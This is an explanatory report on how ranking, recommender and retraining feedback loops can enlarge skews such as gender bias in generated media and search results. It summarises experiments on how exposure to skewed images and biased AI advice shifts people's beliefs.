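Each retraining then multiplies the odds of seeing a man by 1.05. The third and fourth columns each change one assumption. In the third, the ranker uses clicks per view and divides views according to each group's size and click rate. In the fourth, half of all views come from random browsing of the library.

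| Retrainings | Men, using total clicks | Men, using clicks per view | Men, using total clicks, half of views random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 1 | 53.2% | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 53.2% | 53.2% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 53.2% | 53.2% |
| 20 | 74.2% | 53.2% | 53.2% |

When a ranker is retrained on total clicks, pictures of men gain clicks partly because the ranker showed them more often, and the next retraining counts those clicks as further evidence that users prefer them. Retraining on clicks per view gives the same 5% preference every time, so the share of pictures showing men stops rising.

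The loop can also shrink a skew. If users clicked pictures of women 5% more often, men's share would fall to 49.6% after two retrainings, but it would keep falling and reach 39.9% after ten.

A ranker can enlarge a skew without retraining if it shows only the highest-scoring items. Suppose men make up 52% of the pictures in a library, scores follow a bell curve, and pictures of men score 0.1 standard deviations higher on average. Men then make up about 59% of the top 1%.

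### Recommenders trained on their own recommendations

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated such a loop with 100 users and ten new items per round. In each round, every user picked one item they hadn't picked before, based on how much they expected to like it and its place in the list. An item in tenth place had to be about six times as appealing as the item in first place to be picked over it.

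Four of the recommenders resembled real ones. One ranked items by popularity, one matched items' attributes to the user's tastes, and one used the choices of the user's friends. The fourth used matrix factorization, which infers tastes from patterns in everyone's past choices. For comparison, a fifth put items in random order, and a sixth, ideal recommender had perfect information about what each user would like.

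Chaney and colleagues measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number at least one had picked. If two people each picked ten items and five were the same, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%. People with similar tastes should like some of the same things, so the researchers compared each pair's overlap with the same pair's overlap under the ideal recommender.

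When the recommenders learned from users' choices only once, halfway through, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. All four realistic recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did when retrained every round, and the gap kept growing. Ranking by popularity had the largest effect across the whole population.

The extra similarity brought no matching gain in usefulness (how much users liked what they picked). The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the training data to correct for the recommender's influence. This could both make users less alike and make the recommendations more useful, which fits the clicks-per-view column in the table.

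The simulation shows how the loop can work, but not how large the effect is on a real platform. Its users had fixed tastes and no desire for variety, and its recommenders were old designs. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate that going back to matrix factorization would lower engagement by 4% and make viewing less varied.

### Individual and population variety

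A recommender can increase the variety each person sees while reducing the variety across the population. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, illustrate this with four users who each consume a different item. If a recommender leads all four to consume the same two of those items, each person goes from one item to two, while the population as a whole goes from four to two.

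*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports a similar effect in an experiment at a large North American retailer, with 1.1 million users and 82,290 products. Some users saw "people who bought this also bought" recommendations, and others saw none. The recommendations concentrated total sales on fewer products, even when individuals bought a wider range. People explored new kinds of products, but similar people explored the same ones. Niche products sold more than before but lost market share because popular products gained more.

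Experiments at Spotify and Netflix found the opposite effect on the population. Holtz and colleagues studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country, so their recommendations were already fairly uniform. Compared with these, personalised suggestions increased the variety of podcast categories across the population by 6%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, individual variety was 11.5% lower with personalisation. Holtz and colleagues warn that this figure isn't causal, because personalisation also changed who listened. The extra listeners it attracted streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each, too few for much variety.

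*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. For 60 days, one group kept an old version of the recommender while the other received every improvement. The improvements moved viewing from the top 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, and barely affected the least popular half. The chance that two randomly chosen plays were of the same title fell by 1.2% in relative terms, and users watched 1.2% more distinct titles. All the researchers worked for Netflix.

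| Platform | Comparison | Individual variety | Population variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | No recommendations | Sometimes higher | Lower |
| Spotify | The most popular podcasts in each demographic group | Lower, but not a causal estimate | Higher |
| Netflix | An older recommender | Higher | Higher |

These results are compatible because each experiment compares recommendations with a different baseline. Personalisation adds variety when it replaces a list of hits. The Netflix result can't show whether people would watch a wider or narrower range with no recommender.

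The experiments may also be too short to show what the loop does over time. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that when users followed recommendations more often, individual variety generally rose while population variety fell by up to 28%. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) attributes the individual rise largely to comparing different rates of use at a single time. In its simulations, stronger recommendations could give people a wider selection at first, but each person's variety then shrank over successive rounds.

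None of this work tracked a skew in generated media. Its most relevant finding is probably that recommenders favour popular items because they have more data on them. Most popular items are older and human-made, so this should hold back new generated items at first. It would then favour any that became popular.

### Whether search favours AI-written text

A search system could also favour AI text because of how it is written. Dai, Zhou and colleagues named this preference *source bias* in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023). They had Llama 2, an open language model, rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages without changing the meaning. Then they mixed the rewrites with the originals and searched the combined collection. In a check of 100 pairs, people judged the two versions equally relevant at least 98% of the time, though the judges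 were the researchers and their colleagues.

Older search programs match words. Neural retrievers turn the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then look for the closest match. All four neural retrievers that Dai and colleagues tested favoured the AI versions, whereas word matching mostly favoured the human ones. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also found that word matching favours human text when people write the queries.

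Later tests found the bias again in the retrievers first studied, but not in neural retrievers generally. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) compared retrievers before and after training on examples that people had labelled as relevant to a query. The table shows how often a correct passage came first in the Wikipedia searches.

| Retriever | Human version first | AI version first |
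|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| ANCE | 22.2% | 29.1% |
| BERM | 18.6% | 31.6% |
| TAS-B | 25.7% | 27.6% |
| Contriever, before training on labels | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Contriever, after | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| E5, before training on labels | 33.2% | 19.7% |
| E5, after | 26.1% | 35.1% |

Contriever and E5 switched from favouring human text to favouring AI text after labelled training. But some retrievers without labelled training also favoured AI text, including one that ranked the AI version first 21.8% of the time and the human version first 7.7% of the time. Training on AI-written passages produced a strong preference for AI text, so the bias could reinforce itself if developers train retrievers on a web that is increasingly AI-written.

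*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on every dataset, and 61 of these 70 results were statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results. When Huang and colleagues trained three of those eight on relevance labels, the number of results favouring AI text rose from 16 to 38 out of 42.

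Labelled training is therefore a well-supported cause, but it is less clear what retrievers learn from it. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that retrievers overrate predictable text, which language models tend to write. Huang and colleagues found that passages labelled relevant are also more predictable than others, so a retriever could learn predictability as a shortcut. But the correlation between predictability and retrievers' scores was only 0.02 to 0.03. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers themselves and found that it matched relevance barely better than chance. A weak overall correlation could still matter when two passages mean the same thing, but predictability is probably only part of the explanation.

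In the Wikipedia searches, the four retrievers that Dai and colleagues tested ranked the AI version first 1.07 to 1.7 times as often as the human version. With equal numbers of both, AI text would take 52% to 63% of the first places that went to a correct result. These figures can't be applied to the web, because AI pages there are rarely careful rewrites of human ones and search engines also consider other factors, such as a site's reputation. In the Google results that Graphite examined, AI articles were half as common in first place as in the results overall, the opposite of what source bias alone would produce.

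Chatbots that search the web may choose sources differently. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. This doesn't show whether the chatbots favour AI text, because the share of AI text among the pages they could have cited is unknown.

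Source bias may extend to pictures. Xion and Nejdl cite studies that found a similar preference for generated images and videos in search.

### Gender stereotypes in search results

Ranking can convey a stereotype even when every document in the results is accurate. In *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement*, Fabris, Purpura and colleagues (2020) developed a way to measure this in text searches using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that programs assign to words according to how people use them. Ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", define a gender direction, and each word's score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that direction. "Sister" scores 0.31 and "brother" −0.22. Among words for jobs, "hygienist" falls on the female side and "electrician" on the male side.

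The measure compares the scores of the query with those of the documents the ranker returns. A ranker reinforces stereotypes if searches for stereotypically female topics return documents full of stereotypically female language, and likewise for male topics. Fabris and colleagues applied the measure to word-matching, embedding-based and neural rankers on a collection of news articles. Removing the gender direction from the embeddings did not eliminate the bias, because other directions also carry information about gender. Fabris and colleagues accept that some of the pattern is unavoidable, since different subjects have their own vocabulary.

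To measure gender bias in image search, researchers usually count the men and women in the results. *Fairness in Image Search* (Dash, 2023) describes a 2015 study by Kay and colleagues, which found that Google's image results for jobs slightly exaggerated each job's gender imbalance and slightly underrepresented women overall. Both effects reduced the number of women shown in male-dominated jobs, but they tended to cancel out in female-dominated jobs. Researchers can't tell from such counts how much of the skew comes from the ranking and how much from the pictures available to rank.

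Kay and colleagues also found that people asked to choose the best picture for a job tended to pick one that matched the stereotype. That makes the small click preference in the 52% example plausible, although for a stereotypically female job the preference would favour pictures of women.

### Exclusion, filters and avoidance

Laboratory tests show that developers can reverse a retriever's preference for AI text. Dai and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever a retriever scored an AI version above its human original. With a mild penalty, one retriever slightly favored human text, and with stronger penalties it favored human text much more than it had originally favored AI text. Dash reordered the top 100 image results for each of ten jobs to balance gender, and reports fairer rankings with competitive relevance.

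Platforms can also show people less generated media overall. If generated pictures with a 5-point skew fell from 25% to 5% of what people see, the shift they cause would drop from 1.25 points to 0.25. But if human-made pictures are skewed further in the same direction, hiding the generated ones makes the overall skew worse.

Deezer excludes AI-generated tracks from its recommendations, and those tracks account for a small share of its streams. The effect of the exclusion has not been measured, because that would require a comparison with similar listeners who still got the tracks recommended. The same problem applies to Google's results, where AI articles may rank lower because of their quality, their age or the sites they appear on.

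Filters have an even less certain effect. They work only for people who switch them on, and only on items the platform has identified, so AI images still reach Adobe Stock customers who filter them out. People who dislike generated media can deliberately avoid only what they recognise. Almost none of the listeners in Deezer's survey could recognise generated music by ear, so avoidance probably has little effect where labels are missing.

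## What skewed media do to the people who see them

In experiments, people who see skewed pictures shift their beliefs towards what the pictures show by roughly an eighth to a bit more than a quarter of the skew. But researchers have nearly always measured this shift within minutes, using skews far larger than 5 points. Claims about how a small skew affects beliefs over months or years are still based mostly on argument.

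### Beliefs about who does a job

The best-known experiment, reported in *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), had 423 Americans search Google. One group searched for pictures of 22 occupations and uploaded one for each. Another searched Google News and uploaded written descriptions of the occupations, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

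A news story can mention a doctor without giving the doctor's gender, but a photograph usually shows it. On the same scale, ignoring direction, the uploaded pictures were 0.42 more gendered than the uploaded texts. The picture group's own associations were 0.06 stronger than the text group's, which is 3% of the scale and about a seventh of the difference between the uploads. They were also 0.06 stronger than the control group's, so searching for text had no detectable effect. The difference was much larger for some occupations. The text group rated "model" at −0.32, and the picture group rated it at −0.62.

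Because these scores don't include direction, the 0.06 means that gender associations became stronger overall. People associated female-typed jobs more with women and male-typed jobs more with men.

Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how much faster people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts than the reverse. The picture group scored higher than the control group immediately afterwards, and three days later it was still the only group that did. Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results suggestive, partly because researchers disagree about how reliable the test is. The three-day result doesn't show whether the 0.06 difference in stated beliefs lasted.

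Generated pictures can have a similar effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. Fifty people saw these pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while another 50 saw fractals. Before and after this, both groups looked at sets of six faces (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and picked the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager.

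The people who saw the generated managers picked White men 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% after. In the group that saw fractals, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 13. Glickman and Sharot found the effect again in a follow-up with a slightly different task, but they didn't test how long it lasts.

A larger experiment tested what people believed about women's share of seats in the lower house of their national legislature. In *Finding the white male*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2024) showed 607 people in the US and UK a page of Google image results for that house, with either equal numbers of women and men or one woman for every nine men. Participants viewed the page for at least 20 seconds. The skewed page lowered their estimates of women's share by about 11 percentage points in each country,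 compared with the balanced page. A second experiment, with 781 Americans, found a drop of 11.5 points.

| Experiment | Skew in the pictures | Shift in answers | Shift as a share of the skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) | 0.42 more gendered than the texts | 0.06 | 14% |
| Glickman and Sharot | 85% White men, against 32% in participants' earlier choices | 7 points | 13% |
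| Rohrbach and colleagues | 10% women, against 50% | 11 points | 28% |

The last column is only a rough guide because the experiments measured different things, such as whether people chose a White man as the most likely manager or how many managers they thought were White men. The shift may be larger in the parliament experiment because people who have just seen a page of results about parliament can reasonably treat it as evidence.

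Real search results were also much less skewed than that page. When Rohrbach and colleagues checked image searches for parliaments in 56 countries, women made up about 29% of the people shown, and in most cases their share of the images did not differ detectably from their share of seats.

None of the three experiments tested a skew of a few points. If people moved 28% of the way towards a 5-point skew, their estimates would shift by 1.4 points. Individual errors in the parliament experiment had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so detecting that shift 80% of the time would take about 1,150 people in each group. If the skewed pictures made up only a quarter of what people saw, detecting the smaller shift would take about 18,000 people in each group.

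### Women who look younger online

Skewed media can also affect beliefs about age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women consistently looked younger than men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. On the film site IMDb, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male celebrities.

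In one experiment, 459 Americans searched for either pictures of occupations or unrelated things, then estimated the average age of people in each occupation. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded one of a man for the same occupation.

That figure probably overstates the pictures' effect, because participants chose which ones to upload. Someone who already thinks of librarians as young women may well upload a picture of one. Compared with the control group, people who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 1.75 years lower and people who uploaded a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years higher, a gap of only 2.4 years. Even the control group guessed ages 2.15 years younger for jobs they thought of as female. In the picture group, the gap between jobs illustrated with a woman and jobs illustrated with a man was 0.84 years wider. Those 0.84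 years are probably closer to the pictures' effect, though they still depend partly on which pictures people chose.

ChatGPT was skewed in the same direction. Guilbeault and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names. On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. When the same model scored the résumés out of 100, each extra year of age added about 0.04 points, so a 1.6-year difference changes the score by about 0.06 points, which would matter only to an applicant right at the cut-off. The difference in experience could matter more to a human reader.

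### Judgements made alongside a biased AI

People who work with an AI see its judgements repeatedly, often on the same task. In a separate experiment, Glickman and Sharot had 50 people judge whether the faces in arrays of 12 were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad. After each judgement, participants saw an AI's answer, which was "more sad" about 65% of the time.

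Participants' "more sad" answers rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last, even though they answered before seeing the AI's response and so couldn't simply copy it. People who saw answers from other humans, who were much less biased than the AI, showed no such rise. Participants who believed the AI's answers came from a person picked up less of its bias, and their "more sad" answers reached 55.3% in the last block.

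This is good evidence that repeated interaction can build up a bias within one session. But the faces were ambiguous and on screen for only half a second, and the AI was supposedly trained for the task. We can't assume the effect of the financial-manager pictures would grow the same way, because Glickman and Sharot measured it only once.

Biased advice can also strengthen or reverse a stereotype. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people. Participants chose personality traits that seemed to fit photographs of strangers. They judged 24 faces on their own, then 24 with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers chose the recommended traits in the first two experiments. In the other two, GPT-3.5 wrote short descriptions based on traits the researchers supplied.

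Without advice, participants chose somewhat stereotypical traits for men and women. Stereotypical advice strengthened this tendency, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it. Neutral descriptions removed the bias in one experiment but not in another, where GPT-3.5 had more freedom over the wording.

Allan and colleagues compared the bias in people's choices with the bias in the advice:

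| Experiment | With stereotypical advice | With counter-stereotypical advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1: recommended traits | 37% | 21% |
| 2: recommended traits | 46% | 29% |
| 3: GPT-3.5 descriptions | 51% | 45% (difference not significant) |

They conclude that stereotypes spread more easily than challenges to them. But these percentages include the bias that people started with, which raises the first column and lowers the second. If people in experiment 1 started with a bias 11% as large as the advice's and moved 29% of the way towards either kind of advice, they would score about 37% and 21%, even though both kinds were equally persuasive. Participants did follow counter-stereotypical advice less often when the face was a man's, which is some separate evidence of resistance.

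The advice stayed on screen while people chose, so these experiments show how far people follow biased advice, but not whether they stay biased without it. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. Participants wrote essays recommending a career for someone, using a deliberately biased language model, a neutrally configured one or no AI, and always wrote the final text themselves. With the biased model, 71% of the essays recommended a job that fitted the person's gender stereotype, compared with 45% without AI and 39% with the neutral model. Deliberate bias therefore spread into what people wrote. The results without AI and with the neutral model did not differ detectably, so the study doesn't show that an ordinary model makes career advice more stereotypical.

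### Comparing real people with generated ones

Exposure can also push judgements away from what the pictures show. In a hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues, 570 Americans rated job applicants with fixed written qualifications. For some participants, eight of the profiles had generated faces, chosen because earlier raters had found them very attractive. Others saw ordinary or retouched photographs on those eight profiles. All participants also rated the same 12 real candidates.

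Participants who had seen the generated faces would have interviewed 72.5% of the real candidates, compared with 77.4% among participants who had seen only ordinary photographs. The first group also rated the candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness. Seeing many images of beautiful doctors might therefore lead people to expect doctors to be beautiful, and to think less of the doctors they meet.

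Retouching had no such effect, but the retouching was slight, so this result doesn't show that generated faces are worse than heavily edited ones. The generated faces averaged 5.75 on a seven-point attractiveness scale, and the real ones averaged 2.99. That gap of 2.76 points is wider than the gaps of 0.34 to 2.06 points between ordinary generated faces and photographs in the team's audit, so everyday generated pictures probably have a smaller effect. The experiment also covered only one job and one session.

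Labelling pictures as AI-generated may not help much. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which generated faces of varied race and gender reduced people's biases, while less varied ones increased them. Adding an AI label to the pictures made no detectable difference. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, by contrast, people learned more of the bias when they knew the answers came from an AI. The two results are compatible, since knowing that an adviser is a trained AI may make it seem more reliable, while a label on a portrait gives viewers little information about financial managers.

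Across five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults, *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) found that offering people fewer stereotypical pictures to use led to less biased choices. Awareness alone didn't stop people from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless.

### The older argument about television

Researchers have argued since the 1970s over whether years of skewed media change beliefs. George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, found far more violence in television drama than in real life. His *cultivation theory* predicts that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it. For example, they might overestimate their chances of becoming victims of crime.

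The usual test compares heavy viewers with light ones. *Two Decades of Cultivation Research* (Morgan and Shanahan, 1997) combined the available studies and found an average correlation of about 0.09. Suppose half the population are heavy viewers, and half of all people believe that most strangers are dangerous. A correlation of 0.09 would mean that about 54.5% of heavy viewers believe it, compared with 45.5% of light viewers.

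Television may not cause that gap. People in dangerous neighbourhoods have good reason both to be afraid and to stay in and watch television. In 1980 the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed survey data that Gerbner's team had used, and found that most of the relationship disappeared when he adjusted for several background characteristics at once. Gerbner's team replied that television draws different groups towards the same outlook. If it makes people in safe areas more afraid and people in dangerous areas less so, the average can stay the same while people's beliefs become more alike. Critics objected that a theory that allows for both outcomes is hard to disprove.

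Comparing heavy and light television viewers can also miss a real effect. If television shifts heavy viewers by 6 points and light viewers by 4, the comparison shows a difference of only 2 points. Generated media pose the same problem, because people who never use an image generator still see its pictures in advertisements and slides.

Finding the same pattern in media and in people's minds also doesn't show which caused the other. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, found that more abstract words have more masculine associations in online text and images. When people say the first words that come to mind, they also give more masculine words in response to abstract prompts. People may have learned this association from the web, or they may have already held it and expressed it in what they wrote online.

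Stronger evidence comes from places that got television at different times. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) studied the spread of the Globo network across Brazil. Globo's soap operas showed families much smaller than most in Brazil at the time. Women, particularly poorer women, had fewer children in areas that received the signal. This suggests that years of exposure can change even major decisions. But the skew was large and the characters were popular, so the finding is weak evidence about the effect of a 5-point lean in pictures that people barely look at.

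### Whether small effects build up or fade

Psychologists who take small effects seriously often cite baseball as an example. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), Robert Abelson calculated that differences in batters' skill explain only about a third of 1% of the variation in whether a single turn at bat produces a hit. Over a season, though, the better batters get many more hits.

A small bias can add up across many decisions. If seeing skewed pictures makes employers 1 percentage point more likely to reject a woman, a million decisions about women will produce 10,000 extra rejections. This can happen without employers becoming more biased with each picture they see. It is a separate claim that repeated exposure keeps shifting the same person's beliefs.

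The face experiment supports that claim over 300 trials, but it also suggests the effect may have a limit. By the last block, participants said "more sad" 61.4% of the time, close to the AI's own 65%, so if they were learning to match the AI, they had little further to shift. People also correct their own biases. Before they encountered the AI, participants started with a slight bias towards "more sad", which disappeared within a few blocks. Outside the laboratory, people also meet real doctors and financial managers, which may counteract the media's effect on their beliefs.

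A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose a person's belief starts out accurate and the pictures they see have a skew *S*. Each day's pictures move the belief a fraction *a* of the remaining distance towards the skew, and a fraction *d* of the shift fades before the next day. In the long run, the shift settles near

S × a / (a + d)

With a skew of 5 points and *a* at 1%, the shift in points is:

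| Days of exposure | Every day adds the same amount | Learning, no fading | Learning, 1% fades daily | Learning, 10% fades daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 365 | 18.3 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The "same amount" column can't be right for long, because it implies that people believe in a skew more than three times as large as the one they see. The other columns are all plausible. They differ by a factor of about ten after a year but are identical after one day, so a 20-minute experiment can't show which is right, however many people take part.

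Cultivation theorists would expect something like the middle columns, since television repeats the same pictures for decades, while sceptics would expect the last column. The three-day result on implicit bias fits slow fading slightly better, but it comes from a disputed test and a single follow-up.

### Field data that would decide it

The most useful study would be a long field experiment. For several months, a platform could show half of its users generated pictures of doctors in which 55% are men, show the other half pictures in which 50% are men, and survey both groups along the way. It could then show everyone the balanced pictures and survey them again a month later. About three-quarters of any shift in the first group's answers will be left by then if it fades by 1% a day, but only about 4% if it fades by 10% a day.

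Researchers could also study changes that developers make anyway. When an update alters how often an image model draws women as doctors, researchers could survey people before and after, comparing those who see many of its pictures with those who see few. They would need records of what people saw, since most people can't reliably recognise generated media, and far more participants than a typical laboratory study has. Spiro's Metaculus study, for example, used real behaviour over time but was unlikely to detect the expected effect.

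Changes in vocabulary are easier to study than changes in belief, because people leave dated records of the words they use. No comparable archive exists of what people thought a typical doctor looked like before image generators, so researchers studying beliefs would have to start collecting data now.

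## What happens when models are retrained on generated media

Developers train new models partly on text and pictures from the web, some of which earlier models made. This feedback loop could enlarge a skew in two ways. A directional bias could grow, so that a model that draws 55% of doctors as men leads to one that draws 60%. The outputs could also become less varied, so that the next model draws the same share of men but with fewer kinds of faces. Keeping the old training data protects well against random errors but only slows a bias that always points the same way.

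### How a directional bias can grow

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives an example with photos of women who work in healthcare. The photos don't show whether a woman is a doctor or a nurse, and two-thirds of those in the training data have the label "nurse". A model that always chooses the most likely label will call all of these women nurses. If people post those labels online and the developer retrains on them, the share of "nurse" labels in the data rises. If half of the new labels came from the model, the share would climb from 67% towards 83%. A model that instead picks labels at random, in the proportions it learned, would leave the share at 67%.

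The same reasoning applies to generated media, with the prompt in place of the photo and the generated picture or text in place of the label.

Suppose that one round of training adds at most *d* points of bias to whatever bias the data already have. In each round, the dataset gains *m* new items from people and *k* from the latest model. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias then never exceeds

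(m + k) / m × d

A short calculation gives the same limit. Let *s* be the generated share of the new data, k / (m + k), and *b* the model's long-run bias. The human items have no bias, so the combined data have a bias of s × b. Training adds *d*, so b = s × b + d, which gives b = d / (1 − s).

With a *d* of 2 points, the limit is 2.7 points if a quarter of the new data are generated, 4 points if half are, and 20 points if 90% are. But a bias can take a very long time to get near its limit. The table is for a developer that starts with one batch of unskewed human data, adds batches of the same size, retrains after each one and never discards any data.

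| Generated share of each new batch | Bias after 10 batches | Bias after 100 batches | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 points | 2.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 50% | 3.3 points | 3.8 points | 4 points |
| 90% | 5.2 points | 8.2 points | 20 points |
| 100% | 5.9 points | 10.4 points | None |

Keeping the old human data in the training set slows the growth of the bias a lot. In the 90% row, the bias is still less than halfway to its limit when the dataset is a hundred times its original size. If a developer trained each model only on the newest batch, the bias would reach 13 points by the tenth model.

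Taori and Hashimoto tested the limit by having models label new pictures and retraining them on the results. In one dataset, half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share it labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. When it supplied half of the new labels, the share rose by 0.3 points. The models also became more accurate, because the dataset had grown tenfold.

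A second dataset had photos of people doing activities such as cooking. In the activities that leaned female, about 70% of the people were women, but the first model already labelled 90% as women. This makes *d* about 20 points, so the formula gives an uninformative limit above 100%. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women was 97% when models supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when they supplied half. In activities that leaned male, the share labelled as men rose over the same rounds, so an average across all the photos would have hidden much of the change.

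The third test used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to finish sentences. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks, which were common in its repetitive outputs. When the model sampled words at random, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most likely text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7 and passed the predicted limit. The proof of that limit requires *d* to hold in every round, whatever the data look like by then, but the prediction used only the first model's error.

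### What could raise or lower the limit

The proof also assumes that new human data stay as they were before the loop began, which fails if people have shifted. In the experiments on audiences, people's answers moved by up to about a quarter of the skew in the pictures they saw. If the media people make moved a quarter of the way towards the model's bias, the limit at a 50% generated share would rise from 4 points to 5.3. If it moved all the way, there would be no limit. Even a quarter is probably too high, because people also see plenty of media that the model didn't make.

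Users can reduce the bias, because they pick and edit much of what they post, while the formula counts the model's raw outputs. If they pass on 60% of the bias, the limit falls from 4 points to 2.9 at a 50% generated share, and from 20 points to 4.3 at 90%. Users' choices therefore matter most when generated data dominate. They reduce the bias only if they move the outputs back towards the original baseline. If users prefer pictures that fit the stereotype, their choices add to the bias.

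Retraining could add a fixed number of points to a model's bias or multiply it. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) proposes a toy model in which bias compounds like interest on a loan. If each generation multiplies it by 1.2, a 5-point bias becomes 31 points after ten generations. The toy model has no limit on bias and no fresh human data. If half of the data came from people with a steady 5-point skew, the model's bias would settle at 7.5 points. If only a tenth came from people, the bias would keep growing until it reached its maximum possible value, because each generation would multiply the inherited part by 0.9 × 1.2, which is more than 1.

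Low temperatures and some kinds of tuning exaggerate majorities, an effect called sharpening. When the split is nearly even, sharpening multiplies a bias in this way. A *g* of 1.2 turns 55% into 56%, so the excess over an even split grows from 5 points to 6. Bohdal and colleagues' version may therefore describe a small skew better than a fixed *d* does, at least for a model that sharpens a little in each generation.

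### A language model trained on its own biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a loop of this kind and measured gender bias after each round. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote a new ending for each biography from its first 30 tokens, so on average slightly over half of each text was generated. They trained the model on these texts, had it write new endings to replace the old ones, and trained it again, for five rounds. In a second version, the model saw three human biographies as examples and wrote each new one from scratch.

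In the bias test, the model read real biographies and chose between two professions for each, such as attorney and paralegal. The gender gap in the table is the difference between how often the model chose the right profession for men and for women in the same profession, combined across the 28 professions as a root mean square. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25%. The human-only columns come from a control model that kept training on the original biographies.

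| Extra rounds | Perplexity, new endings | MMLU, new endings | MMLU, human-only | Gender gap, new endings | Gender gap, written from scratch | Gender gap, human-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1 | 42.1% | 42.1% | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 13.6 | 42.0% | 40.3% | 15.8 | 16.4 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 39.5% | 38.2% | 15.4 | 18.8 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 35.5% | 36.3% | 15.9 | 15.6 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 33.8% | 34.6% | 20.4 | 13.9 | 12.6 |
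| 5 | 10.6 | 32.1% | not run | 19.4 | 13.5 | not run |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow before the usual signs of a failing model appear. In the first round, the gap widened by almost 3 points while perplexity improved and MMLU barely changed. However, they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so part of the improvement may be because generated biographies are easier to predict than human ones. Perplexity also fell to 12.0 in the human-only control, where the model saw the same texts repeatedly.

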